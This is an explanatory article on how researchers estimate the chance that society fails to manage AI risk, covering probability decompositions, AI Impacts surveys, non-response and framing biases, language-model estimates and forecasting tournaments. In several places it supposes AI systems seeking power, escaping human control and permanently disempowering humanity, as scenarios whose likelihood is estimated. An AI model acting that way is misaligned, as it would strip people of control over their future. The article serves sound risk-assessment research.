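# Methods for estimating the probability that society fails to manage AI risk

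## What it means for society to fail, and how that differs from AI catastrophe

Researchers and forecasters have tried for about a decade to estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a civilisation-scale disaster. People in the field call this probability P(doom), short for "probability of doom", and usually mean the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. The term became prominent in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, and drew fresh attention in autumn 2026. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported growing interest in it after a warning from the AI company Anthropic, and *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%.

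The probability that society fails to manage AI risk differs from P(doom) and can't be inferred from it. Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a large 2023 survey asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and that the median answer was 5%. History provides evidence about how society responds to danger. There has been no AI catastrophe to study, but governments and industries have often learned of other dangers and then acted late, too little, or well. Using both kinds of evidence requires a formula with a term for each.

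### How failure and catastrophe connect

The formula involves three events:

- H, the hazard: AI systems exist that are able to cause catastrophe unless someone does something to prevent it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the word more broadly, for any source of danger with the potential to harm.
- F, management failure: firms, governments and international bodies do not take measures sufficient to prevent serious harm from the hazard in time.
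- C, AI catastrophe: the harm that a given study asks about. The threshold varies a great deal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise), gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples, which is far below extinction.

The identity that links them is

P(C) = P(H) × P(F | H) × P(C | H and F)

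The vertical bar means "given", so the conditional probability P(F | H) is the chance of failure in futures where the hazard arises.

Suppose someone thinks the hazard has a 0.5 chance of arising, that society would then fail with probability 0.4, and that failure would lead to catastrophe half the time. The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. This person's P(doom) is 10%, but their answer to "will society manage the hazard if it comes?" is that it fails 40% of the time. Working backwards from the 10% is impossible, because very different views of society give the same product:

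| Hazard arises | Society fails, given the hazard | Catastrophe, given hazard and failure | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The probability of catastrophe gives only a lower bound on the probability of failure given the hazard, because no factor in the product can exceed 1. A researcher who answers 5% to the survey question could put the probability of failure given the hazard anywhere from 5% to 100%.

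Multiplying conditional probabilities in this way is always valid, even when the events are not independent. But treating the product as the total probability of catastrophe assumes that catastrophe happens only if the hazard arises and management fails. Whether this holds depends on how one judges failure. If one judges by results, any catastrophe shows that the measures were insufficient, so the assumption is true by definition. If one judges by conduct, asking whether governments did what a competent regulator would have done at the time, catastrophe can happen despite good management, and the formula needs another term. If good management still leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe, that term adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.015 to the example, raising the total to 0.115. The three-factor product is therefore a lower bound when historical cases are scored by conduct.

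Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies six conditional probabilities to estimate about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 (he later raised his estimate to over 10%). He makes the same concession, that catastrophe could arrive even if one of his premises is false. He also warns of two biases in such estimates. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the product. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have come true. This second bias matters a lot for P(F | H), which concerns governments in a world that already has AI systems capable of catastrophe. Those governments will probably have seen evidence that today's have not, and may be more frightened, or more dependent on the technology.

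*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) provides a precedent for a three-factor product. It multiplies the probability that a risk causes a catastrophe, the conditional probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and the conditional probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, all within a fixed timeframe. These factors follow the stages of the disaster's spread, whereas the identity above has a separate factor for society's conduct. The paper's result that halving any factor halves the product also applies here, so halving the factor for society's conduct through better management lowers the overall probability as much as halving the probability of the hazard.

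### Four grades of failure

"Failure" can mean anything from slow regulation to human extinction, so anyone estimating its probability has to specify how severe a failure they mean.

A late response works, but only after avoidable harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note, for example, that people used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it damaged health. Many countries later banned it, but too late for workers who had already breathed it in.

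An inadequate response is action on too small a scale to stop the harm. Carlsmith gives climate change as an example. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896, and the issue began to receive attention at the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, but the problem was still growing when he wrote.

Large but recoverable harm is a disaster after which society rebuilds. The Covid-19 pandemic is an example, even though one estimate that Carlsmith cites puts its cost in the United States alone at about $16 trillion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that even harm to a whole civilisation is not existential if humans survive, enough capacity remains or can return, and people keep or can regain meaningful agency.

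Irreversible loss is harm that no later policy can undo. For example, hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow, a large marine mammal, within about thirty years of its discovery in 1741. Sienicki and Sienicki count human extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and permanent disempowerment as irreversible losses. In permanent disempowerment, people may stay alive and even prosper, but they lose their influence over the long-term future.

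Whether society's response was late or inadequate is a separate question from whether the outcome was recoverable or irreversible. A historian who counts late responses is gathering evidence about P(F | H). Estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires an estimate of how often late responses end in disaster, and for most past dangers they did not end in anything close to extinction.

Even one person's estimates can vary a good deal with the choice of grade. The probabilities for Carlsmith's first four steps multiply to about 13.5%, his implied chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. His last two steps, in which the damage grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone and this amounts to an existential catastrophe, lower the figure to about 5%. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave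 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes both estimates. They are conditional on someone building such AI, so they leave out much of what P(H) covers.

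A probability estimate also needs a deadline. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe per year would come to about 10% over ten years and about 40% over fifty. Carlsmith says that dates later than 2070 would raise his estimate. The survey question with the 5% median gave no date.

A longer deadline makes it less likely that society fails to respond, even though it makes catastrophe more likely, because a slow government has more time to act. What looked like failure after ten years may count as a late response after forty. An estimate of management failure therefore has to state how long society had to respond and when that period began, such as at the first credible warning or once scientists agreed. An analyst who starts from the first warning will find far more delay.

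### Base rates, reference classes and calibration

To estimate P(F | H) from history, an analyst collects a reference class of past hazards that resemble AI in the relevant respects. The base rate is the share of those hazards that society failed to manage. If society failed to manage eight out of twenty, the base rate is 40%.

It is difficult to decide which past events are similar enough to the one being forecast to supply a base rate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start with car insurance. An insurer can use past accidents among drivers in the same city, perhaps narrowed by age or type of car, and choosing a different group might shift the estimate by 20% or so. They then quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on Greece's possible exit from the eurozone, which could be classed as a failed negotiation, a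 withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion, each with its own base rate. They argue that extinction through AI has no usable reference class, which leaves forecasters guessing. They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the estimates had become no more rigorous since.

Their argument is strong against any base rate for P(H) or for P(C | H and F), since no past case involved machines that might escape human control. It seems weaker against a base rate for management failure, because there are records of how legislatures, companies and regulators have responded to other dangers. But the estimate can vary widely depending on which dangers the analyst counts.

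Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that things they give a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and far more when the events are rare. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never states a figure below 1%. A 95% chance of telling from their scores which is better would require on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster who habitually reports one-in-a-million risks as one-in-a-hundred could therefore have an excellent track record. The problem is much milder for questions about society's response, such as whether a parliament will pass a given law within three years, because such events are common enough to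 test forecasters on.

A stated probability can also mix randomness with ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is 1/3 if you extrapolate from those faces, 1/6 if no hidden face has a star, and 4/6 if they all do. Lohn thinks ignorance dominates in the case of AI, and he says experts do not know, among other things, how society would respond. A 40% chance of management failure might therefore be based on a long record of similar cases or on almost no evidence, and a reader needs the range around the number to tell which.

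### When the estimate affects the outcome

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a published forecast that governments will fail may change the outcome, because governments may act on it. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods for analysing AI risk, gives this as one reason to write out catastrophic scenarios, since a society that has such a scenario is better placed to respond. In the example above, a warning that cut P(F | H) from 0.4 to 0.2 would cut the probability of catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.05. If no failure then followed, the forecaster would look too pessimistic, even if 0.4 had been right for a world in which nobody acted on the warning.

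Reassuring forecasts have a similar problem. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some low estimates surely allow for governments banning or curbing the technology. Such an estimate is low partly because regulation is possible, so it doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and object to using a single number at all. They consider it "defeatist" to give one probability instead of several that each assume a different response by society. Someone may have a high P(doom) because they think the world mostly cannot prevent catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. If listeners mistake the second view for the first, they may give up on measures that would have worked, making the forecast more likely to come true.

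Two people can agree on the probability of AI catastrophe but disagree about whether society can reduce it. Suppose Anna thinks that catastrophe has a 50% chance whether or not governments agree on strict limits to AI development. Ben thinks that the chance is 5% with such limits and 55% without them, and that governments have a 10% chance of agreeing. Ben's overall figure is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.50, the same as Anna's, but he has a strong reason to campaign for the limits and she has none.

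Conditional estimates meet this objection. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky himself says people should want "action-conditional doom". The post also recommends separating how hard the problem is from how competently humanity will handle it. The 2026 Delphi study did something similar, asking its experts about one future with business as usual and one with pragmatic mitigations. A commenter on the LessWrong post predicts that people will quote an estimate made for one set of conditions as if it were a forecast of what will actually happen.

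A government choosing a policy needs Ben's conditional estimates, 5% and 55%, and has little use for a forecast of its own choice. An outside observer estimating whether society will fail also needs Ben's 10%, the chance that governments agree to act. Asking for conditional estimates does not produce this figure, and the handling of earlier dangers is more relevant to it than to the other two.

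## Surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running survey of what AI researchers expect from their field. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and her colleagues ask people who have recently published at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do various kinds of human work, and how good or bad that will be for humanity. The median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, which journalists often report as the view of the field, comes from the 2023 round.

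### The four rounds

AI Impacts drew the samples for its 2016 and 2022 surveys from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they collected about 21,800 names, found working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered each of them $50 to take part. Of those, 2,778 (15%) responded.

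Since 2022, AI Impacts has asked some respondents how likely they think it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It asks others about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023, it introduced a third version, which adds "within the next 100 years" to the first question. Each respondent sees at most one version.

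The 2016 round included only a less specific question, which AI Impacts has kept in later rounds. Respondents assume that machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for the worst outcome, and the median was again 5% in 2022 and 2023.

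These results are for the general extinction question. The respondent counts cover each whole round, but only a random subset of each sample got this version (149 people in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023).

| Round | Sample | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | Not asked | Not asked |
| 2022 | Two conferences | 738 | 15.7% | 5% |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 16.2% | 5% |
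| 2024 | Six venues | 1,580 | 18.3% | 10% |

AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Across the three versions of the extinction question, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

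### The people who didn't reply

About nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. If their opinions differ from those of the people who did, the results suffer from non-response bias. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom warned of this when they invited the 100 most cited people in AI to an earlier survey, before 2014. They wrote in their letter, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces, that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody replied.

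The largest possible bias is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share r of the invited researchers reply, and that a share p of those give a probability of at least 10%. The silent ones might all have given less than 10%, or they might all have given more. The share among everyone invited therefore lies between r × p and r × p + (1 − r). With r = 0.10 and p = 0.51, the bounds are:

- lowest: 0.10 × 0.51 = 0.051
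- highest: 0.051 + 0.90 = 0.951

So the 51% is consistent with a share of anywhere from about 5% to about 95% of the researchers invited. The median for that group could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how the nine tenths who did not respond would have answered.

Neither extreme is believable. The lower one requires that every researcher who would have said "at least 10%" replied, while only one in twenty of the others did. The next table shows how much the two groups' response rates must have differed for various true shares, given an overall response rate of 10% and a 51% share among those who replied.

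| True share who would give at least 10% | Response rate in this group | Response rate among the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 25% | 20% | 7% |
| 40% | 13% | 8% |
| 51% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 7% | 16% |
| 95% | 5% | 100% |

If the true share is only 25%, worried researchers must have been about three times as likely to reply as the rest. The gaps that AI Impacts has measured between demographic groups are smaller. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, Grace reports that in 2023 women took part at about 66% of the base rate, and people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia at 84%. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues say that most groups responded at similar rates. If worried researchers were one and a half times as likely to reply as the rest, a gap about as big as the one for women, the true share would be about 41%.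 But the bias depends on how response rates vary with opinion about AI risk, not with demographics, and nobody has measured that.

Grace argues that researchers' opinions about AI risk can't have had much effect on who responded. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. People who opened the survey could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey. Even if the 5% who dropped out had been the least worried people in the sample, and another 5% who were equally unworried had skipped the extinction question, the median estimate would still have been 5%.

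Her best evidence is that respondents who had hardly considered the subject gave the same median estimate as the whole sample. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Only 10.3% had given the subject a great deal of thought, and nearly all professional AI safety researchers would be in that group. If the same proportion held in 2024, and everyone in that group gave at least 10%, removing them would lower the share of respondents at or above 10% only from 51% to about 45%.

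This is good evidence that safety campaigners did not produce the headline result by responding in disproportionate numbers. It is less informative about people who never opened the survey. Among researchers who have hardly thought about AI risk, those who agree to answer questions about the future of AI may be more open to dramatic predictions than those who ignore the invitation. The evidence also comes from 2023, and the response rate has dropped since then.

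Some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article about the 2023 round, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that he had declined after reading the questions because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't take part either, but only because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do extra work. She suspected that non-responses like hers skew the sample towards junior people. Refusals like Dietterich's make the results too pessimistic, whereas those like Mitchell's might not bias them in either direction.

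Grace knows of a few cases like Dietterich's, and a tiny informal poll suggested that opinion might explain about 10% of non-responses, though she thinks this unlikely. If all of those people would have given less than 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 51% to about 46%. Together, these rough corrections suggest a true share between 40% and 50%. A much lower share would require a stronger link between worry about AI and replying to the survey than anyone has found, but nobody has looked for that link directly.

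Paying people more could help show how those who don't reply would have answered. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that AI Impacts had spent about $138,000 on payments in 2023, and suggested instead inviting a random 4,000 researchers and offering each perhaps $100. The same money would then pay for 1,380 replies, a response rate of about 35%. With a 51% share among respondents, the worst-case bounds would narrow to about 18% and 83%, which is still very wide. Grace suggests offering higher payments to some respondents and estimating how this affects their answers.

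### How the wording changes the answers

Framing effects are easiest to see in the questions about dates. AI Impacts asks some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others when this will be true of every occupation. Both groups are supposed to consider only feasibility and ignore adoption. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, respondents on average gave a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2042 for all tasks and by 2098 for all occupations. In 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116. The dates for tasks and occupations ought to be close together, since an occupation consists of tasks.

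Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. People who get the occupations question first have to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, which might make full automation seem harder. They may also picture more physical work, or think about adoption despite being instructed not to. Only the tasks question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The answer format also affects the estimates. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each probability put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away.

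These gaps matter for estimates of management failure because the time society has to respond depends on which answer is right. Counting from the end of 2024, governments have about 18 years if the tasks answer is right and 74 if the occupations answer is. A safety regime that takes thirty years to build would be ready in time only if the occupations answer is right.

The extinction question looks more stable, with means between 14.4% and 19.4% for the three versions in 2023. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the general category includes it. Yet the mean for the version about control was 19.4%, against 16.2% for the general one, and the gap was larger in 2022 (20.5% against 15.7%). The 2023 difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not chance. Each person saw only one version, so no individual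 contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism seems to have made extinction feel more likely.

On the looser question, respondents in 2023 gave the worst outcome a mean probability of only 9%. This is oddly low, because that outcome includes extinction and respondents assume that human-level AI exists, both of which should raise the probability. Respondents may have given the worst outcome less because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

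All of these wordings mention extinction, so comparing them can't show whether mentioning it inflates the answers. Dietterich thinks the survey concentrates on how much to worry when it should carefully analyse the risks. He also objects that respondents must assume human-level AI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. This objection applies to the looser question but not to the three versions of the extinction question, which don't make that assumption. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.

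Other critics suspect that funders influence the results, because AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a philosophical movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. She also said it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please a funder.

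Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other group's. If AI researchers reacted the same way, the survey's figures would be close to meaningless. Grace doubts they would, because someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole percentage would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Survey respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than other respondents', although they had presumably come across other small probabilities. Both points are reasonable, but nobody has run the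 experiment on AI researchers.

Rounding causes a smaller problem. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median tends to be either 5% or 10%. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question, and in 2024, 51% did so across the three extinction versions combined. When that share crosses one half, the median can double with hardly any change in opinion. The mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so it would be misleading to report that researchers have doubled their estimate of extinction risk.

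### Who is in the sample

Groups who chose to get involved with AI risk give much higher figures than AI researchers in general.

| Group | Harm and deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
| 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
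| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% range | 50.5% |

The 59 safety leaders were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. Their median is two and a half times that of the 2024 researchers, even though their question had a deadline of 2100, which should have made it lower. They know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, but people who found those arguments unconvincing would rarely have chosen to work in the field. The figures also leave out anyone who didn't agree to make their answers public. Several attendees separated extinction from disempowerment, and one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. AI researchers may make the same distinction, in which case calling their answers "extinction risk" overstates what they meant.

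*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likely reasons for the Harvard audience's high pre-event estimates. People chose to attend. The organisers also added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development to AI Impacts' question, offered ranges where AI Impacts had asked for a number, and asked the question more than two years later. Without the parenthesis, respondents could allow for the possibility that governments would step in. Ruling out that possibility should raise their estimates, and the size of the increase would show how much they trusted governments to act, but nobody put both wordings to the same audience.

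Researchers can seem much less concerned about existential risk when a survey asks a different question. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. The description fits a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4% according to AI Impacts. Its result is compatible with the 2024 AI Impacts survey even if both samples are representative. Someone who thinks that deepfakes are certain to do damage, and that extinction has a 10% chance, may well name deepfakes as their main concern. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities: 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 43% for AI causing a catastrophe.

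AI Impacts probably reaches too few people at the companies that build the most advanced models, because it finds researchers through their publications and these companies have been publishing less at the six venues. Their staff have seen systems that outsiders haven't, and some of them are very worried. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10% appeared earlier, said it covered the next decade, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary changed this to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50% without a deadline. Marcus Williams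 of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The company staff who published estimates volunteered them during a public argument, and a colleague who thinks the risk is 0.1% had less reason to post. Their figures therefore can't replace a survey of the companies. Adding the missing staff to the sample wouldn't change the overall result much. If they should make up a tenth of the sample and all of them gave at least 10%, the share of respondents giving at least 10% would rise from 51% to about 56%. Someone who gives their answers extra weight for inside knowledge would arrive at a higher share, but that weight depends on a judgement about expertise, not on the sampling method.

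Selection into the field may also bias the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the expected dates too early. The effect on the risk estimates is harder to guess, because people who believe AI will become very powerful may expect it to go well or badly.

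The same cautions apply to surveys reported in the press. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 34% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34% chose faster progress. Opinion may well have moved since then, but the two results don't establish a trend, because favouring a slowdown is different from feeling most optimistic about one, and the samples may differ too.

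### What AI researchers know about

To estimate the chance of extinction, a respondent has to judge what future systems will be able to do and whether engineers can make them safe. They also have to judge how companies will behave under competition, whether legislatures will pass laws, and whether states will keep to treaties. AI researchers have no special knowledge of legislatures or treaties. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack expertise in non-technical influences on AI, or general skill at forecasting. Panels of experienced forecasters are an attempt to supply that skill.

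The respondent has to combine all of this into one number, which nobody can separate into its parts afterwards. The version about inability to control AI is slightly narrower, but people could lose control either because the technical problem has no solution or because nobody made companies use a solution that existed. Respondents could not say how much of their estimate depended on what governments do, whereas the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave separate answers with and without mitigation.

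Respondents may not have been thinking much about society's response. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If society needs time to prepare, losing 13 years should make failure more likely. But the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. Governments began to discuss AI regulation seriously in 2023, and respondents may have thought that this made up for the lost time. It seems at least as likely that many of them were expressing general worry and did not work through the steps. Dietterich believes that most respondents don't carry out a careful risk analysis.

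Researchers' forecasts of AI progress haven't been especially accurate. In a 2023 survey, they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years. By September 2026, the L.A. Times was reporting that people already used AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. The forecast allowed for a substantial chance of earlier success, and a newspaper summary is a loose test of whether AI has reached the milestone. Still, a gap of about two decades suggests that the respondents underestimated the pace of progress. If they did, society has less time to manage the risks than they assumed, and their estimates of the probability of catastrophe may therefore be too low.

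The survey has one question about society's response that draws on what researchers know. In 2024, 72% of respondents said that society should give AI safety research more or much more priority than it does, up from 70% the year before. However, researchers in most fields would like more research, and an opinion about present efforts is weak evidence of whether governments will have done enough by the time dangerous systems exist.

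### What the survey can still show

Some conclusions hold despite these problems. In the 2024 round, about 760 published AI researchers (51% of 1,489) gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a probability of at least 10%, and that count stands however the non-respondents would have answered. AI Impacts cites this kind of evidence as one reason to listen to researchers' guesses, since people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried. The evidence is enough to justify investigating the danger seriously, even if the individual numbers are rough guesses.

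By the earlier formula, the 26% of respondents who gave a probability of at least 25% should also think that society has at least a 25% chance of failing to manage dangerous systems if they arise. This assumes that the respondents judge management by its results.

AI Impacts repeats its questions almost word for word, so changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the estimates from any single round, as long as the biases stay about the same. In 2023, respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample, so adding four venues that year probably didn't distort the comparison much. The change from 2023 to 2024 is less certain because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

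The survey is also good evidence that AI researchers disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90% of answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. Quoting the median as the view of AI researchers hides this disagreement, since many of them would reject it as much too high or much too low.

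### Asking language models

In November 2026, Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 large language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question. He ran each model five times at each of its settings. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers.

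These results are not equivalent to agreement among 241 more independent experts, because language models learn from overlapping text, which probably includes the published surveys and even the question itself. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by the training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour.

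Shared errors can greatly reduce the precision gained by averaging many estimates. By a standard formula, if n estimates are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. For 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The true correlation is unknown, and even two would overstate what the models add to the researcher surveys, because the models probably learned from those surveys.

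The match with the researchers' latest median doesn't confirm the models' estimates either. Half of the models came out before March 2026, months before AI Impacts published its 10% median, so their estimates can't have come from that figure. But they could have come from earlier rounds, which produced medians of 5% and 10% and means of up to 20%. A rough average of such figures would be close to 10%.

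Kauk did find one pattern that simple copying doesn't explain. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. But he found no clear link between a model's release date and its estimate, even though newer models are usually more capable than older ones at the same price. This weakens one possible explanation, that more capable models might assess the danger more accurately. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar answers when developers leave published estimates out of their training data. Until someone does this, the models' estimates should add no weight to the human estimates they were trained on.

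## Forecasting panels and tournaments

Participants in forecasting tournaments give probabilities, as survey respondents do, but the organisers define each event precisely enough that anyone can later check whether it happened. The organisers also reward accuracy and ask participants to explain their forecasts in writing. They recruit some participants, called superforecasters, for their record of accurate short-run forecasts, mostly about geopolitics and economics.

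The meaning of these estimates also depends on how each study defines the outcome. The AI Impacts survey counts severe and permanent disempowerment alongside extinction and lets respondents decide what qualifies as disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute, which has run the largest tournament on existential risk, counts a catastrophe only if more than 10% of humans die within five years, and an extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people remain. A future in which AI systems permanently take power over a healthy population would count in the survey but not in the tournament. The institute's extinction figures should therefore be lower than the survey's, even if the same people supplied both.

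### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute held this tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They made individual forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams, with prizes for good written reasons. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

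| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, compared with 88 superforecasters. The forecasts are also old, since participants could revise them only until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

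The tournament's organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes the tournament's report, which found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and with money on offer for persuading others. The middle half of the AI experts still gave estimates from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

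After the tournament, the institute tested whether superforecasters had given low figures simply because they doubted that advanced AI would arrive this century. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world as profoundly. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens once such systems exist, including how well people manage them.

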